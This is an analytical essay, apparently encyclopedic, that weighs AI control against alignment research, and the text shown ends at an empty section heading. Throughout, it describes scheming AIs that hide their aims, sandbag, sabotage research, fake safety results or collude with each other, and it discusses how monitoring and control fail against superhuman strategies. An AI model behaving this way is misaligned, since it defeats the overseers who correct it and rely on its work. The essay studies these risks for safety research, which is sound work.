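# Whether AI control research is a bridge to alignment or a false comfort

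## What AI control is and where the dispute began

AI control is a branch of AI safety research that studies measures meant to prevent unacceptable outcomes even if an AI is misaligned and tries to subvert those measures. Alignment, an older line of work, tries to give an AI aims and dispositions that do not lead it to work against the people it serves. Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety organisation, introduced control as a research direction at the end of 2023, and Google DeepMind has since made it part of its safety strategy. Some safety researchers think control does not address most of the danger, and at least one has argued that it could make a catastrophe more likely.

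Alignment research tries to build AI that does not want to cause harm, while control research tries to stop AI from causing harm even if it wants to. A bank uses the second approach when it relies on a vault, daily counts and cameras to stop dishonest cashiers from stealing. Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris drew a similar comparison in 2024, in Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*. They wrote that companies that take security seriously assume some employees are compromised, because making sure that none are is too hard. Greenblatt and Shlegeris want AI companies to use both alignment and control, so that a hostile AI could cause a catastrophe only if both failed.

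The comparison has limits. Cashiers are separate people, so if one steals, the bank learns little about the rest. But an AI company will probably give most of its internal work to copies of whichever model is best at it. If that model is misaligned, a large part of the company's AI workforce is misaligned at once, as Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind pointed out in her talk *AI Control: Addressing Risks from Agentic Internal Deployments*. Control also protects only while people maintain it, just as a vault protects only while it is locked. Greenblatt and Shlegeris object to calling a system "aligned" when people mean that it is safe to use with controls in place, because the word may lead them to drop those controls.

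### Judging an AI by what it could do

Control research concentrates on scheming, in which an AI covertly and strategically pursues an objective against its developers' wishes. (Greenblatt and Shlegeris use the word more narrowly, for AIs that choose their actions to improve their chances of eventually seizing power.) A scheming AI would hide its aims and behave well in tests, and might sabotage experiments that could expose it.

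Researchers find alignment hard to verify because an AI that behaves well now may be doing so in order to cause trouble later. Shlegeris made this point in April 2024 in an interview with Daniel Filan, *AI Control with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt*. Greenblatt added that nobody knows how AIs represent intentions internally, so it is unclear whether a given change in training makes hostile aims more or less likely.

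Control avoids the problem by using safeguards that are meant to work whatever the AI's motives are. To test them, testers assume that the AI is hostile, search for the most damaging thing it would be able to do under the safeguards the company plans to use, and estimate how likely it would be to succeed. The safeguards include limits on what the AI can access, monitoring of what it does, and checks on its work. If the best attack the testers can find almost always fails, the company can use the AI without having settled whether it is a schemer. Greenblatt and Shlegeris also count it as a success if the company catches an attempted attack in time. They argue that clear proof of hostile intent would make a shutdown far more likely.

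The assessment is still difficult, because the testers have to be at least as good at finding attacks as the AI is. They also have to measure its abilities correctly even if it is sandbagging, that is, deliberately performing below its ability. Greenblatt and Shlegeris guess that if an evaluation puts the chance of catastrophe from a scheming AI below 1%, the real chance is more like 5% to 20%. No experiment supports that range, but it comes from the method's inventors, and it implies that a company's reported figure could be too low by a factor of five or more.

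Redwood's approach also assumes that people can trust weaker models to help with the guarding, because those models are not capable enough to scheme. In the interview with Filan, Shlegeris said he was confident that GPT-4, then a leading model, was not scheming. His reasons were informal. He used it constantly, and it gave poor answers about how it would seize power. He said he wished he had a better answer. On its current page, *AI Control*, Redwood Research expects trustworthiness to become harder to verify as models get better at recognising when somebody is testing them. It concludes that bounding the damage from an untrustworthy model matters more than before.

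### Which systems the argument is about

The case for control concerns early transformative AI, meaning the first systems able to speed up research greatly. They would be roughly at the level of human experts and well below superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every cognitive task. Greenblatt and Shlegeris describe these early systems as ones that could substantially reduce the risk from later AIs, probably by speeding up research and some other work by a large factor, "perhaps 30x".

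They expect such systems to be dangerous without safeguards. A system that understands its own situation, makes complicated plans and writes software well enough to do research could use the same skills to escape and gain power. They also expect these systems to be controllable for a while, though they do not expect this of a wildly superintelligent AI. Control depends on people and trusted weaker models checking the work of the strongest model, and those checks provide little assurance once the gap in ability grows too wide. At that stage, they write, safety will have to depend on alignment or on some other method that does not yet exist.

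People call control a bridge mainly because of automated alignment research, which is alignment research done largely or wholly by AI systems. Human researchers have no accepted method for aligning a superintelligence. If AIs at about human level could do years of alignment research in months, and control kept them from ruining it or escaping in the meantime, they might help find a method before a superintelligence is built.

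### How the debate unfolded

The idea of confining a dangerous AI is older than Redwood's work. In the interview, Filan recalled that safety researchers had talked a lot about "boxing" some ten years earlier. Greenblatt conceded that one could rename control "boxing", but thought the older word misleading because it suggests an extremely powerful system that is allowed to do almost nothing. Redwood had in mind systems about as capable as people, with fairly broad permissions, because a company that wants a lot of work from them has to let them act. Greenblatt also stressed watching the AI over a wide range of situations, which the word "boxing" doesn't convey.

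Greenblatt and Shlegeris knew that people worried about an AI takeover had heard such proposals before and rejected them. Earlier proposals usually ignored that scheming AIs would collude with one another and try to evade detection. Greenblatt and colleagues started from the assumption that they would in their paper *AI Control: Improving Safety Despite Intentional Subversion*, which Redwood Research's *Reading List* dates to December 2023. They tested several safeguards in a simple programming setting and showed how to evaluate whether a set of safeguards would hold.

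In a 2024 essay, Greenblatt and Shlegeris turned this research into a recommendation to AI companies. They claimed that companies need "no fundamental research breakthroughs" to control early transformative AI, and contrasted this with alignment, where no known technique could establish whether a model was scheming. Control would still take effort. They expected that a company whose work AI had already doubled in speed would spend perhaps 10% of its resources on maintaining it. Against scheming, they judged work on control much more tractable than work on alignment over the following eight years, and worth an investment at least similar in size. They said their confidence came from thinking through a great many cases and was hard to justify briefly.

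John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, published the best-known objection in January 2025. In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, he argued that scheming by early systems is a small part of the total danger. He thought people were more likely to die because developers trust slop and use it to build a superintelligence. Slop is work that looks good to its reviewers but is wrong or useless, without any intent to sabotage. Shlegeris replied beneath the essay that it was a reasonable statement of control's main limitations, but that it gave no good argument for devoting less than, say, 20% of all safety research effort to control. He thought it was robustly good to stop early schemers from escaping or massively sabotaging research. About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that they had found their disagreement without ever debating it. He expected scheming in early systems to be either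 unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris expected the opposite.

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, began drafting a different objection before Wentworth's essay appeared and published it on 11 March 2025. *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* argues that control may prevent useful warning shots, which are harmful or alarming incidents short of catastrophe that could prompt a serious response. The world would then be left with only catastrophes and incidents too minor to change anything. Greenblatt answered that looking for misbehaviour is more likely to produce alarming evidence than to suppress it.

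If Wentworth is right, control can work as intended and still matter little, whereas Kulveit argues that its success can do harm. All the parties were arguing from forecasts. Kulveit described his text as mostly a guess at how things would play out, and Shlegeris admitted that he had not justified any numerical estimate of control's importance in detail. Shlegeris also said that control "isn't a complete game plan and doesn't claim to be", which narrows the dispute to what else has to go right and whether control makes those things more or less likely.

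### What developers say control is for

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind describe two lines of defence against misalignment. Training should produce an aligned model, and if it does not, security measures around the model should prevent severe harm. They call the second line "AI control" and treat the AI as an untrusted insider. Their plan covers systems that match or exceed the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and it leaves the novel risks of superintelligence to future work. If AI speeds up its own development and leaves people little time to react, they write, AIs may have to take on more of the safety research. Their approach is not mainly aimed at producing an AI that does such research, but they say it could be adapted for that purpose.

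The company's AI Control Roadmap of June 2026 keeps the same order of defences for the AI agents that Google uses internally. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) calls alignment the primary defence and control an additional layer that provides assurance "even if alignment is imperfect". It compares the agent to a rogue employee who already has access to the office, and to a learner driver whose instructor has a second set of brakes. The threats considered include agents that quietly degrade alignment or safety research, according to *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (Kahn, 2026). The company labels the roadmap version 0.1 and hopes to fold it into its general safety framework once the roadmap matures.

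After analysing a million coding tasks, Google DeepMind reported that most of the events its monitoring system flagged came from agents that had misunderstood a request or been overeager to fulfil it. Catching these errors is useful, but it provides little evidence of how the system would perform against an AI that was trying to avoid notice.

OpenAI describes similar measures without making control a separate programme. *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement of OpenAI's principles that readers were discussing by March 2025, proposes stacking several defences so that all of them would have to fail before an incident occurred. If a model's risks came to outweigh its benefits, OpenAI might confine it to constrained environments, limit it to trusted users, or release some of its outputs instead of the model itself. One reader, commenting under Kulveit's essay, took this to mean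 that OpenAI would keep using AIs it knew to be scheming for internal alignment research. The wording allows that reading but does not require it. OpenAI does say it believes greater machine intelligence can help align superintelligence, though it calls this "not yet proven".

By the summer of 2026 such safeguards were slowing OpenAI's work. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused internal access to a model trained for long-running tasks after seeing failures that its earlier tests had missed. The company restored limited access after improving the model's alignment and adding monitoring. In August OpenAI wrote that its standards for monitoring, alignment and security "must stay ahead" of the risks, and that it had temporarily slowed its scaling to meet them.

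These statements differ in emphasis from Redwood's essay. Greenblatt and Shlegeris want to rely on control for a limited period and put off wildly superintelligent AI for as long as weaker systems can do the necessary work. The companies present control more as an ongoing layer of security that lets them keep using stronger models. Shah and Flynn close by saying they intend to "confidently deploy capable AI today" while they keep building for the future.

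### A bridge or a false comfort

A commenter on Wentworth's essay *The Case Against AI Control Research* called control a stopgap that could either provide time to solve the real problem or hide it until it is too late, and declined to predict which. Either outcome is possible even if the safeguards work.

Control would be a bridge if people could still contain the first systems able to do serious alignment research, and if the research those systems produced were sound and people could verify it. Developers would also have to avoid building anything uncontrollable until that research was finished. This last condition is demanding. Greenblatt and Shlegeris themselves thought that if companies developed AI as fast as possible, the time between the first useful, controllable systems and the first uncontrollable ones would quite likely be too short, perhaps six months or a year.

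Control would be a false comfort if it contained AI systems but did not lead to alignment. No AI would escape or succeed at sabotage, but the alignment research would look convincing and be wrong, or the company would use the time it had gained to make its models more capable. The company would treat each attempt the safeguards stopped as further evidence that they were good enough for the next model, until it built a model for which they were not.

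## The argument that control buys time for alignment, premise by premise

Advocates of control have made the case for it as a bridge in pieces, across essays, interviews and comment threads. Put together, the pieces form an argument with six premises:

1. Human researchers working alone will probably not solve alignment before somebody builds a superintelligence.
2. AIs able to help with the research will exist before AIs that nobody can contain.
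3. Some of those helpers may be scheming.
4. Control can stop scheming helpers from causing a catastrophe while people still get useful work out of them.
5. People can check that work well enough to rely on it.
6. The work reaches a stable end point, at which safety no longer depends on control, before anyone builds a system that control cannot hold.

Control research by itself aims only to make premise 4 true. Shlegeris called control research "just a research direction" in the comments on *The Case Against AI Control Research*. The other premises depend on how hard alignment is, how AI develops and what developers do with the time they gain.

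Premises 1 and 3 describe the problem, and it would be good news if either were false. If people could solve alignment unaided, they would not need AIs for it, and if no AI schemed, developers could use AIs as researchers without guarding against them. The other four premises must all be true for the argument to work. As an illustration, if each had an 80% chance of being true given that the ones before it are, the chance of all four being true would be about 41%.

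One critic in the same thread similarly complained that the case for control as a stepping stone depends on many conditions that are unlikely to hold. Another commenter had argued that control adds value anyway, because things would be worse if AIs could escape, sabotage code or deceive their users with impunity. Both can be right, because control can make early systems safer without buying time.

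### Why people want AI to do the research

Human safety researchers are scarce and work slowly compared with software. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025) describes what could happen if AI companies automated only the work that makes AI more capable. Each generation of AI would speed up the development of the next, while safety work continued at a human pace. Unless safety needed very little work or developers held back, the human researchers would run out of time.

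Carlsmith says only that aligning a superintelligence is "plausibly a huge amount of difficult work". He also lists ways in which people might manage without using AIs to do the research. Alignment could turn out to be easy, superintelligence could be a long way off, or governments and companies could agree on a long pause. Scientists might also learn to run detailed copies of human brains on computers, which would provide researchers who are both fast and human. He thinks it unwise to count on any of these.

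A commenter on *The Case Against AI Control Research* made the stronger claim that most people in AI safety do not think unassisted humans are on track to align very superintelligent AIs within ten years. This is one person's impression of a small field, but it fits Greenblatt's and Shlegeris's view that no existing technique can establish whether a model is scheming. If the impression is wrong, control is no longer a bridge to alignment and is useful only against the dangers of early systems.

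### The alignment MVP

Carlsmith thinks developers should aim first for an "alignment MVP", an AI that safely does all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. MVP stands for "minimum viable product", a business term for the simplest version of a product that does its job. Carlsmith takes the idea from Jan Leike, who proposed it in 2022 while leading alignment research at OpenAI. By 2024 it had become part of the case for control. Greenblatt and Shlegeris, writing for Redwood Research, cited OpenAI's plan to massively speed up safety research as an example of how early AIs could reduce the risk from later ones.

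Carlsmith used to ask how hard it would be for people to align a superintelligence using only their own labour. He now considers that the wrong question, because building an alignment MVP should be no harder. An aligned superintelligence would itself count as an alignment MVP, since it would safely do alignment research better than any human. Once people had an MVP, they could use its help and would be at least as able to align a superintelligence as they were before.

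The reverse does not follow. People might be able to build an AI that matches the best human researchers without being able to align something far smarter than themselves. In that case, the route through an MVP would work even though the direct route would not.

This argument shows that the route through an MVP is possible whenever the direct route is, but not that it is faster. If the simplest safe AI researcher were almost as hard to build as an aligned superintelligence, developers would gain little by building it first. Carlsmith therefore needs a second claim, which he acknowledges is disputable, that an MVP is much easier to build. One reason to believe it is that people can judge a weaker system's work and behaviour more easily than a superintelligence's. He also points out that people expect companies to automate AI development step by step until AIs do most of it, rather than have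 human engineers build a superintelligence directly, so it's natural to look for a similar path in alignment.

People may still be supervising an alignment MVP. Carlsmith uses "hand-off" for the later point when humans no longer play a meaningful part in keeping automated alignment research safe or good. Before hand-off, the AI may do all the research while its safety still depends partly on human supervision. This supervision need not slow the work much, because people could evaluate results as they arrive and step in only when they find a problem. Carlsmith thinks it could in principle still matter even when the AIs doing the research are much better at it than any human.

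A company could pass the point of hand-off without deciding to. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, imagines AI agents that complete 10,000 research tasks a day, each equivalent to four hours' work. A human still has to approve each deployment, but cannot keep up with what the agents are doing and would not notice if they faked their safety results. Clymer would say that such a company has already passed that point, whatever its procedures require. This matters for control because people who cannot follow the work can do little to guard it. The company may still describe its agents as supervised after supervision has stopped making them safer.

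### Whether useful AIs come before uncontainable ones

Carlsmith expects that any AI able to take power from humans could also do alignment research at the level of top experts. Such an AI would probably have to solve a version of the alignment problem itself to make its successors share its aims. If he is right, somebody will probably have an AI capable of this research for at least a while before humans lose control.

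That supports only part of premise 2. It suggests that the ability will exist before a catastrophe, but the first AI to have it might already be too capable to contain. Control needs a period in which AIs are capable enough to help but can still be contained. Greenblatt and Shlegeris expect such a period, but some alignment researchers doubt there will be one. They think that solving alignment requires a deep understanding of how to steer a mind, and that an AI with that understanding could also do many dangerous things.

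If the doubters are right, developers will never have a controlled AI that can do the most important research. They might still use weaker AIs to write code and run experiments, but people would have to supply the central ideas. Carlsmith sees two options if people cannot build an alignment MVP, or if even an MVP would not be enough. They could refrain from building a superintelligence, or try to enhance human researchers, for instance by emulating brains. He worries that enhancing researchers would take a long time, during which developers would have to hold off on building a superintelligence.

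### Three ways to get research from AIs that might scheme

The argument for control requires only a real possibility that some AI helpers will scheme. In the comments on *The Case Against AI Control Research*, Wentworth gave some of his reasons for expecting scheming to be a lesser problem in early systems. It might not arise by default. Even if it did, the AIs might fail to cooperate with one another, or people might catch them with a method as simple as reading their written reasoning.

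According to Carlsmith, scheming would make automated research harder. Developers would have to check results more strictly, since an error could be deliberate. They could not assume that an AI that excels at biology would do equally well at alignment, because a schemer might choose to do worse where its own interests are at stake. It could withhold good ideas as well as supply bad ones, and it might try to escape or manipulate the people around it. Carlsmith describes three ways developers might still get safe, expert-level alignment research.

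In the most favourable case, the AIs that developers want to use do not scheme. Developers would then not need control for the research itself, although they might not know this at the time. They would still have to get good work out of the AIs, and Carlsmith gives ordinary reasons why they might fail. Alignment is a young field, with few examples of good work for an AI to learn from and few experts to judge its attempts. Automating any field also takes a lot of tedious practical work, which developers may not do.

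The next possibility is that scheming does arise by default, but developers detect it or prevent it. In that case, control helps with alignment, because when safeguards catch an AI in a hostile act, developers learn that their training has gone wrong. They can then study how it happened and try to train a model that does not scheme. Clymer thinks researchers can make progress by working out when AIs fake good behaviour and looking for training methods that avoid it. However, a model trained to pass a particular test for scheming may learn to defeat the test. Clymer suggests that researchers check the result with a different test and keep trying, and he says that how hard this will be is a messy empirical question.

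If neither happens, developers have to get safe research out of AIs that are scheming. This is the only case that depends entirely on control, and Carlsmith calls it "quite scary". He writes that it probably requires strong methods for judging the research itself. If developers know that an AI's aims are bad, its good record on other tasks gives them little reason to trust its next piece of work.

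This last approach can also work only for a limited time, because control eventually fails as AIs become more capable. A company that depends on research from schemers therefore has to use that research to develop a better approach, and the schemers have a reason to prevent this.

### Containing an AI and getting useful work from it

Premise 4 contains two claims, and control researchers have studied one much more than the other. In the comments on *The Case Against AI Control Research*, Shlegeris wrote that they had mostly worked on stopping schemers from causing "concentrated catastrophes", meaning disasters that come from a small number of actions, and had started there because it was technically simpler. He also considered it part of control to get useful research out of an AI that is working against its users, and he hoped to do more on it.

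Containing an AI and getting good alignment research from it can require different solutions. An AI that tries to steal its own software and run it elsewhere has to take actions that people might notice and block, but to hold back alignment research, it may only have to leave out its best idea. Failing to contain the AI could bring about the catastrophe that control is supposed to prevent. But a company could be very good at preventing escapes and still fail to get good research from its AI, which would leave it safe for the moment and no closer to aligning a superintelligence.

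Shlegeris has become more optimistic about the technical side. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he said that five years earlier he had thought misalignment in AIs able to replace AI researchers was a really hard problem. He said people now know of about 40 measures that would probably remove most of the problem, none of which seems that hard. But over the same period he had drastically lowered his estimate of how many such measures AI companies have the time or appetite for. His optimism is therefore about what a careful company could do, and a plan that relies on real companies has to assume that they will take only some of these measures.

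### Relying on the results

Most of premise 5 lies outside control research. Shlegeris does not count getting useful research out of a non-scheming AI as a control problem, although he is enthusiastic about other people working on it. Carlsmith is more hopeful about research people can test by experiment or check with formal mathematics than about research they can judge only by thinking it through.

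One commenter on *The Case Against AI Control Research* proposed reducing the difficulty by limiting what people ask a controlled AI to do. Safety teams should have it help with projects they already understand, such as efforts to work out what happens inside AI models, rather than tell it to "solve" alignment and then do what it says. Another commenter doubted that this would be enough, arguing that if superintelligence arrives within ten years and humans are not on track to align it, the new ideas needed will probably have to come from AIs. The commenter added that even asking an AI to finish explaining how models work internally is hardly narrower than asking it to solve alignment.

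Narrow tasks are easier to check than open-ended ones, but they may not produce the breakthroughs that developers want from AI. If developers assign open-ended work and cannot judge the results, they may believe that they have solved alignment when they haven't. That would be worse than getting no useful research, because a company that knows it has failed has a reason to wait.

### Where the research is supposed to end

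People who say that control buys time for alignment can have different goals. Some hope that early AIs will solve the alignment of superintelligence outright. Others want them to help build successors trustworthy enough to take over the work, or to produce evidence that persuades people to slow down.

| End point | What the early AIs must help produce | What people must establish | What must happen afterwards |
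|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence alignment solved | A method that works on AIs far smarter than the ones that found it | The method is correct, without a safe full-scale trial | Developers apply it properly |
| Trustworthy successors | AIs that do safety research at least as well and as reliably as people | These AIs are not scheming and will stay reliable | The successors get enough time to finish |
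| Evidence of danger | Demonstrations of what could go wrong | The demonstrations are sound | Developers or governments slow down |

**Solving superintelligence alignment outright.** Wentworth takes this to be the hope behind control. It relies most heavily on premise 5, because nobody can test a proposed solution on a real superintelligence without risking the disaster it is meant to prevent. Wentworth adds that several generations of AI may lie between the first useful systems and superintelligence. Each generation would then have to remain harmless and also do real work on aligning the next. This is the largest of the three tasks, so the early AIs may need a lot of time.

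One commenter on *The Case Against AI Control Research* rejected Wentworth's account of the goal, writing that the aim is to build successors "at least as trustworthy as humans", which is notably easier. Another described an "exit plan" in which AIs make all human safety researchers obsolete without being superintelligent. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* makes the same point about an imaginary AI company called Magma, which has to build an autonomous AI researcher that can finish the job as well as Magma's own staff could have, not a safe superhuman AI.

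Clymer has worked out this position in detail. He calls the handover "passing the buck" and says his goal as a safety researcher is to put himself out of a job. The company might ask an AI to do all the remaining work of making superintelligence safe, or only to build a somewhat more capable successor that then takes over. It could also ask the AI for advice on whether to hand over the work at all.

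Clymer thinks the handover makes people safer if the AIs are both more capable and more trustworthy than the humans they replace. To test capability, a company could use the AIs for months and compare their judgement with its staff's. It could also leave all safety research from 2024 out of an AI's training data and see whether it rediscovers that year's results. Trust is harder to establish, because the company has to know that the AIs are about as safe as they appear and will remain so until they finish the task.

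The comparison with humans lowers the standard the AIs have to meet. Clymer observes that human researchers include both people trying to do their jobs well and people seeking approval from their peers. An AI could have some of the same faults and still be the safer choice. One objection is that people have far more experience with humans than with AIs, so an AI might have a dangerous flaw that nobody thinks to look for. Clymer agrees and says companies should probably check AIs much more strenuously than they check their employees.

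Clymer offers four reasons that a company might combine to justify its trust. The most direct is evidence that the AIs are roughly aligned and not faking it, in which case they should also try to keep themselves and their successors aligned. The company could also have AIs watch one another after humans can no longer keep up, although he would much rather rely on alignment. Third, AIs could have done so much research on whether to hand over, while humans still controlled them, that further human-supervised work would add little. Finally, the company could reward AIs for behaving safely, much as it gives employees reasons to behave.

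Safety at handover therefore depends mostly on alignment. Control lets a company use an AI without knowing whether it is a schemer, but no company can sensibly give an AI responsibility for all later safety work without knowing this. After handover, people no longer have to check every research result, provided they have verified that the AI is a researcher whose results they can accept.

Greenblatt, who favours much the same goal, has described how a company might reach it. The company would first control AIs that substantially speed up research, and keep controlling them as they became as capable as top human experts. It would then try to rule out serious misalignment in AIs of that level, so that it could relax its safeguards. After that, it would make sure it could trust them on questions whose answers nobody can check. Greenblatt wanted these AIs to have more than three years before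 anyone needed to build substantially superhuman ones, and he thought the whole dangerous period should last perhaps five to ten years.

The least developed part of the plan is the move from controlling these AIs to trusting them. Another researcher asked Greenblatt how he would achieve even this limited degree of alignment. He answered that he had no amazing proposals and that the main plan was to do huge amounts of research with the AIs. He called this a weak point, but added that most realistic proposals have a gap at least as large. The plan is still coherent, because control is meant to provide time to fill the gap, but his answer means that nobody can yet say how much time is enough.

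In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Redwood Research later argued that if developers are going to defer to AIs, they should do so when the AIs are only slightly more capable than the task requires. Deferring here means letting AIs do virtually all the work of developing their successors, deal with outside threats and make the strategic decisions. If developers defer too early, the AIs will not be able to do the work well, but if they wait too long, they will have to judge whether they can trust AIs that they can no longer control.

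Even trustworthy AIs could make small mistakes when they build their successors, and these could accumulate. Clymer hopes each generation would find and correct such errors, for example by using several different versions that can notice one another's faults, though he said he did not know whether this would work. Wentworth's worry about a long chain of AIs therefore remains, but it now concerns whether trustworthy AIs can preserve their standards when they train others. One critic in the comment thread conceded that aiming for trustworthy, slightly superhuman AIs made the case for control much stronger, but was still nervous because the approaches most likely to justify that much trust also seemed to leave the most research undone.

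**Producing evidence of danger.** Early AIs might also help show people that they are not ready to build a superintelligence and that going further would be reckless. Carlsmith considers this valuable even if nobody ever builds an alignment MVP, since AIs short of that level could help provide the evidence. A commenter on *The Case Against AI Control Research* thought Wentworth had given too little weight to this way of succeeding, arguing that few people currently believe that racing to superintelligence is risky and that convincing evidence could make them much more cautious.

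This goal needs only a much weaker version of premise 5. Researchers would have to show, for instance, that a particular way of training AIs produces hidden hostile aims, rather than verify a theory of how to align a superintelligence. Other scientists could repeat the experiment. Control could make it safer to run such experiments with the most capable AIs of the time. The commenter thought control would help only "a bit", and that the point favoured other kinds of safety research more strongly.

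Evidence also has to change what people do. The same commenter acknowledged that each AI company might accept that the race is dangerous but carry on because it trusts itself more than its rivals. If companies or governments did slow down, people would still have to solve alignment or agree not to build a superintelligence, but they would have more time while the slowdown lasted.

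## How capable an AI can become before control fails

Control can give people more time only until AIs become too capable to contain. It works only while no plan available to the AI, including any the safety team hasn't imagined, would be likely to cause a catastrophe. People can hope to establish this for an AI about as clever as they are, because they can look for its best plans themselves. A superintelligence might have plans that its overseers could never have thought of, so their failure to find an attack would be poor evidence that none exists.

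Control's advocates accept that it has a limit. Greenblatt and Shlegeris wrote in their essay for Redwood Research that their approach "won't work for arbitrarily powerful AIs". They expect that a company will eventually be unable to make its safeguards hold without giving up too much of the AIs' usefulness. It will also become unable to tell whether the safeguards hold. The second problem may matter more, because the company could then pass the point where control fails without knowing it.

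Shlegeris and Greenblatt don't think control becomes worthless the moment an AI surpasses people. In the comments on *The Case Against AI Control Research*, Shlegeris wrote that control techniques probably reduce the risk from models that are "moderately superintelligent", though he added "whatever that means". Greenblatt titled a 2025 post for Redwood Research *Jankily controlling superintelligence*, using a slang word for "in a makeshift, unreliable way". Makeshift safeguards may make a disaster less likely, but no company could cite them as good grounds for believing that one will not happen.

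### Controlling options and controlling motives

Carlsmith explains the limit by distinguishing motivation control, which shapes what an AI wants, from option control, which shapes what it can do and what it gains by cooperating. On his account, an AI goes rogue when it prefers its best rogue option to its best cooperative one. That preference depends partly on the AI's motives: how much it wants power, how much it dislikes the means of getting it, and how much it would mind failing. It also depends on how likely the rogue plan is to succeed. Option control leaves the motives as they are and tries to close off rogue plans or make cooperation more rewarding. AI control in Redwood's sense consists mostly of closing off rogue plans.

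Carlsmith thinks the main obstacle is that an advanced AI may have "superhuman strategies". These include plans that people could not have come up with, and so cannot block in advance, and plans that people cannot recognise as dangerous even while the AI is carrying them out. A plan that people could not have invented but would recognise as dangerous is less of a threat, because an overseer can still catch the AI in the act. People cannot respond to a plan that they can neither foresee nor recognise. Carlsmith says this is the main reason that people in the field have long been sceptical of confining AIs, and he quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom on a confined superintelligence: "sooner or later, it will out."

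Other difficulties make this worse. Overseers may lack the resources to check everything the AI does, or may check it too late. The AI may work against them, and they cannot easily read its thinking. Carlsmith expects that enough computing power could do a lot to ease the first two problems, provided the company has trustworthy AIs to do the checking. He regards those two as less fundamental barriers than the limits of the strategies themselves.

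An AI's options depend on its abilities and its surroundings, so developers could in principle limit either. Limiting abilities works for weaker systems, but by definition it cannot go very far with a superintelligence, so developers would have to rely on securing its surroundings. Carlsmith thinks they could conceivably make these secure enough, but they would need superhuman help to find dangerous plans beforehand or recognise them in progress.

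The help could come from AIs that people have good reason to trust, perhaps a combination of weaker and more specialised systems. Without them, people would have to ask for help from AIs that may also be scheming. Those AIs might collude with the one they are supposed to watch, and a superintelligence might collude in ways that people could neither foresee nor detect. Carlsmith calls relying on potentially scheming AIs "an extremely dicey game". Testing the safeguards has the same weakness, because the testers would need superhuman ability, and even a team as capable as the AI might miss a way around them that the AI would find.

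Rewards for cooperation also become less effective as AIs become more capable. A scheming AI with little chance of seizing power may prefer a fair offer, but a superintelligence that could take everything has less reason to accept a share.

Carlsmith concludes that option control is most promising for early systems and that people should rely on it only temporarily. He thinks developers will need a mature science of motivation control well before anyone builds a superintelligence. He does not dismiss safeguards above that level, because making a rogue plan less likely to succeed can still affect whether an AI attempts it. This effect is most plausible when the AI's motives are only partly bad. The argument gives some support to Shlegeris's claim about moderately superintelligent models, but it relies on an assumption about the AI's motives, and control was supposed to work without such assumptions.

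### Where the limit might lie

Greenblatt and Shlegeris define the limit by specific skills rather than a single level of intelligence. They call a skill "qualitatively wildly superhuman" if it lets an AI do something that a team of people could not do, or could not understand, even with months of work and good tools. Such a skill is harmless in the game of Go but dangerous in a few fields, chiefly hacking, persuasion and the manipulation of scientific results or arguments. If an AI reaches that level in one of these fields, they expect that both the safeguards and the tests of the safeguards will probably fail.

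They argue that the first transformative AIs will probably not have such skills. If an AI were wildly superhuman at everything, a weaker, earlier AI would already have been transformative. The most valuable work also does not require training AIs to be wildly superhuman at hacking or persuasion. An AI could still acquire such a skill by accident, which they call a serious concern. But they expect ability in these fields to rise roughly in step with general ability, though they acknowledge that they have few data points for this.

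The argument depends heavily on this last expectation, but other writers expect more uneven development. *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of superintelligence, predicts that weak AIs will have a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills. Carlsmith likewise expects the abilities of roughly human-level AIs to be lopsided. One dangerous skill could then make an AI uncontrollable while it was still too weak in other ways to do good alignment research.

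People might also misjudge how capable an AI is. In *How useful is "AI Control" as a framing on AI X-Risk?*, a written dialogue between Greenblatt and a sceptic of control, the sceptic feared that an AI could do far more in pursuit of its own aims than people can get it to do. The sceptic pointed out that today's language models are vastly better than people at predicting the next word of a text, yet nobody can get them to show anything like that ability on other tasks. Greenblatt agreed that the problem could be pretty bad, especially for wildly superhuman abilities.

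Some critics accept that control works at first but think it will soon fail. *I think alignment work is more promising than control work* uses the term "control window" for the range of AIs that could take over the world without control research but cannot because of it. The post illustrates this with an invented scale on which an AI needs 200 points to take over an unguarded world and 225 to take over a guarded one. Taking over the world is hard, so an AI at 200 points is already formidable, and each further point means defending against a still more capable opponent. On this view, alignment should scale better because researchers are struggling with training methods and data rather than with an opponent trying to defeat them.

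Several commenters thought the post drew the window too narrowly. One argued that it should open earlier, because AIs too weak to take over could still act on hostile aims. An AI at 150 points on the invented scale, for example, could sabotage or misdirect alignment research and so make takeover easier for an AI at 250. This is a strong objection if control is meant to protect research, as the case for a bridge requires, but it doesn't change the upper end of the window.

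### AIs as able as von Neumann

Commenters on *The Case Against AI Control Research* disagreed about AIs near that upper end. One described a workshop discussion that had distinguished three levels: a weak general AI, an AI about as able as the mathematician John von Neumann or somewhat more so, and an overwhelming superintelligence. The commenter did not accept that control would work on weak AIs but fail at the von Neumann level. They argued that it would become harder and that people might get less out of the AIs, but that people could choose how many to run and on what terms.

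Shlegeris thought Wentworth's position required believing that it did not matter whether huge numbers of such AIs were scheming, which he said "seems crazy to me". He believed the techniques Redwood had already discussed would drastically reduce the risk from these AIs, especially if people used the von Neumanns themselves to test the safeguards. He described a simple check that he thought would make it hard for such an AI to lie about the answer to a question. Wentworth strongly disagreed that the check would be enough, but said he was not claiming the problem was very hard to solve.

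Wentworth mainly answered that this scenario is probably not the one that matters. The critical AIs might arrive before there are huge numbers of von Neumann-level AIs, or the future might be so strange that intuitions about a society of brilliant schemers do not apply. Taking these possibilities together with his doubts about scheming itself, he thought the standard story of scheming far less probable than the alternatives.

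The two claims are compatible. Shlegeris describes what control would do if large numbers of very capable AIs were scheming, and Wentworth says this is unlikely to be the decisive situation. Even if Wentworth is right, he has not shown that control would fail in that situation, so his answer does not refute the case that control can work up to a moderately high level of capability. But that case rests on the judgement of the people who developed the methods, and nobody has yet tested it against an AI that was both that capable and actually hostile.

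### Whether a ceiling makes control useless

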